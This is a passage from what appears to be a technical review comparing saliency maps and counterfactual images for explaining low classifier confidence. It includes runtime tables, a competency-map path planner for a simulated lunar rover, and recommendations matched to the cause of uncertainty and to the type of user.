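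When a photo of a sign is overexposed, a counterfactual shows that the picture is too bright and what it would look like with normal exposure. A map of regions shows neither, whether it colours the whole sign or just its brightest parts. CLUE's signed map is a partial exception, because removing the glare darkens nearly every pixel, and the map shows this as one colour across the image. Changes in contrast are harder to recognise because they brighten some pixels and darken others.

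In the anomaly study by Liznerski and colleagues, the heat map of the green seven similarly missed the problem with its colour.

The 20 km/h sign is a difficult case for both formats. A good saliency map marks the 2 but doesn't show that the classifier has no class for this sign. A counterfactual makes the mismatch clearer but shows the viewer a wrong speed limit, which they may remember. A saliency map together with a list of the speed limits the classifier can recognize would probably be the safest explanation.

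When a digit could be a 3 or an 8, a set of counterfactuals can show both readings. A dissonance map shows where the readings conflict, but the viewer has to work out how they conflict.

Saliency maps are not always faster or simpler than counterfactual images. The times below come from different computers and image sizes, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | What it needs besides an ordinary classifier | Seconds per image |
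|---|---|---|
| Competency gradients | A differentiable competency score | 0.07–0.32 |
| Reconstruction map | An autoencoder trained to fill in missing regions | 0.05–0.11 |
| UA-Backprop | Five trained copies of the classifier | 0.34–0.46 |
| Vacuity and dissonance maps | A classifier trained to output evidence | not reported |
| Autoencoder Reconstruction | The autoencoder in PaRCE | 0.005–0.014 |
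| Latent Gradient Descent | The autoencoder in PaRCE | 1.05–4.27 |
| CLUE | A Bayesian network or ensemble, and a generator | 6.93–18.43 |

The fastest method in the table produces a counterfactual. CLUE's times come from Wang and colleagues, who allowed up to 500 steps per search. Antorán and colleagues stopped after at most 35 steps, so CLUE can probably run much faster than the table suggests.

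### Steering a robot with a map

A machine can use a map that shows which regions are unfamiliar but not why. Pohland and Tomlin demonstrated this with their simulated lunar vehicle. They hid one segment of the camera image at a time, had a network fill it in, and converted the error into a probability that the segment was familiar, much as PaRCE does for a whole image. This produced a regional competency map with values from 0 to 1.

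The planner then uses the map to choose a path:

1. Sample 128 possible paths, each covering the next six seconds.
2. Project each path onto the camera image and find the lowest competency value it crosses.
3. Discard every path whose lowest value is below 0.8.
4. Follow the remaining path that makes the best progress towards the goal. If none remains, back up slightly and turn away from the unfamiliar region.

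A simpler controller turns away when the area near the vehicle has low competency, without comparing paths. Both controllers can use the map all the time or only when the overall score is low. Pohland and Tomlin ran each controller 50 times, ten in each of five scenes with astronauts, a habitat or ladders. The vehicle could collide with something during a run and still reach the goal.

| Information used | Response | Reached the goal | Collided | Average time |
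|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 70% | 69.6 s |
| Overall score | Turn away | 10% | 4% | 82.9 s |
| Map | Turn away | 90% | 10% | 66.3 s |
| Map | Choose a path | 88% | 8% | 66.6 s |
| Score and map | Turn away | 88% | 2% | 66.4 s |
| Score and map | Choose a path | 100% | 4% | 64.1 s |

The large improvement comes from having a map at all. With 50 runs each, the difference between 2% and 4% is one collision. Choosing a path helped most in the scene where the vehicle had to drive between two sets of ladders, because turning away from one set didn't get it through the gap.

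The maps separated familiar from unfamiliar pixels very well, with an AUROC of 0.976. PaDiM, an existing anomaly detector, did about equally well and was roughly eight times faster, taking 0.053 seconds per image versus 0.418. But PaDiM's scores have no fixed range, so it is harder to set a safety threshold such as 0.8.

A counterfactual would be a poor replacement in this planner, which needs a value for every place the vehicle might drive. A map of the differences between two images would mark every redrawn rock as a possible obstacle.

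The planner also depends on the cause being local, which Pohland and Tomlin list as a limitation. If glare made the whole image unfamiliar, every path might fall below the threshold. The vehicle would then keep backing up and turning, even though adjusting the camera might solve the problem. The vehicle also can't avoid obstacles outside its view, and it has no memory of regions it has passed.

### Matching the explanation to the cause and the user

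The blurring and patch tests compare saliency maps with counterfactuals on the same uncertain images, but they first convert each counterfactual into a heat map, so they don't measure what a person would learn from seeing the counterfactual image itself. The two studies that ran these tests didn't include user experiments, and neither did Pohland and Tomlin's work on regional maps.

The bird-teaching experiment by Goyal and colleagues compared a heat map with a counterfactual, but it explained labels rather than low confidence, and the difference could have been due to chance. To compare the two formats for low confidence, experimenters could add a saliency map as another condition in the test proposed for people and language models. They should analyse the results separately for each cause of low confidence, because an average over images of astronauts and overexposed signs would mostly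 reflect how many of each they included.

Until someone runs that comparison, the choice has to be based on what each format can show and on the separate tests. The recommendations below are my judgement from that evidence. If the cause is unknown, it makes sense to start with the fast methods, a reconstruction map and a plain reconstruction of the image, and to try a slower search only if neither shows a clear problem.

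| Suspected cause | Developer improving the model | Operator judging one image | Automated system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar object | Reconstruction map, then hide the object and check whether the score rises | Map over the original image | Regional competency map, to avoid the object |
| Class missing from the training set | Map and counterfactual, with a person's label for the original | Map and the list of known classes | Reject the label and ask for help |
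| Wrong brightness, contrast or saturation | Counterfactual, checked against measurements of the image | Counterfactual with the measured property named | Measure the property and adjust the camera |
| Noise or pixelation | Counterfactual, then add the defect to clean images in steps | Counterfactual, or a request for a new photograph | Take another image |
| Two familiar classes look alike | Several counterfactuals and a dissonance map | One counterfactual for each likely class, marked as possible readings | Wait for a clearer view |
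| Unknown | Reconstruction map beside the original and its plain reconstruction | Warning first, with an explanation only if one clear difference stands out | Slow down or stop safely |
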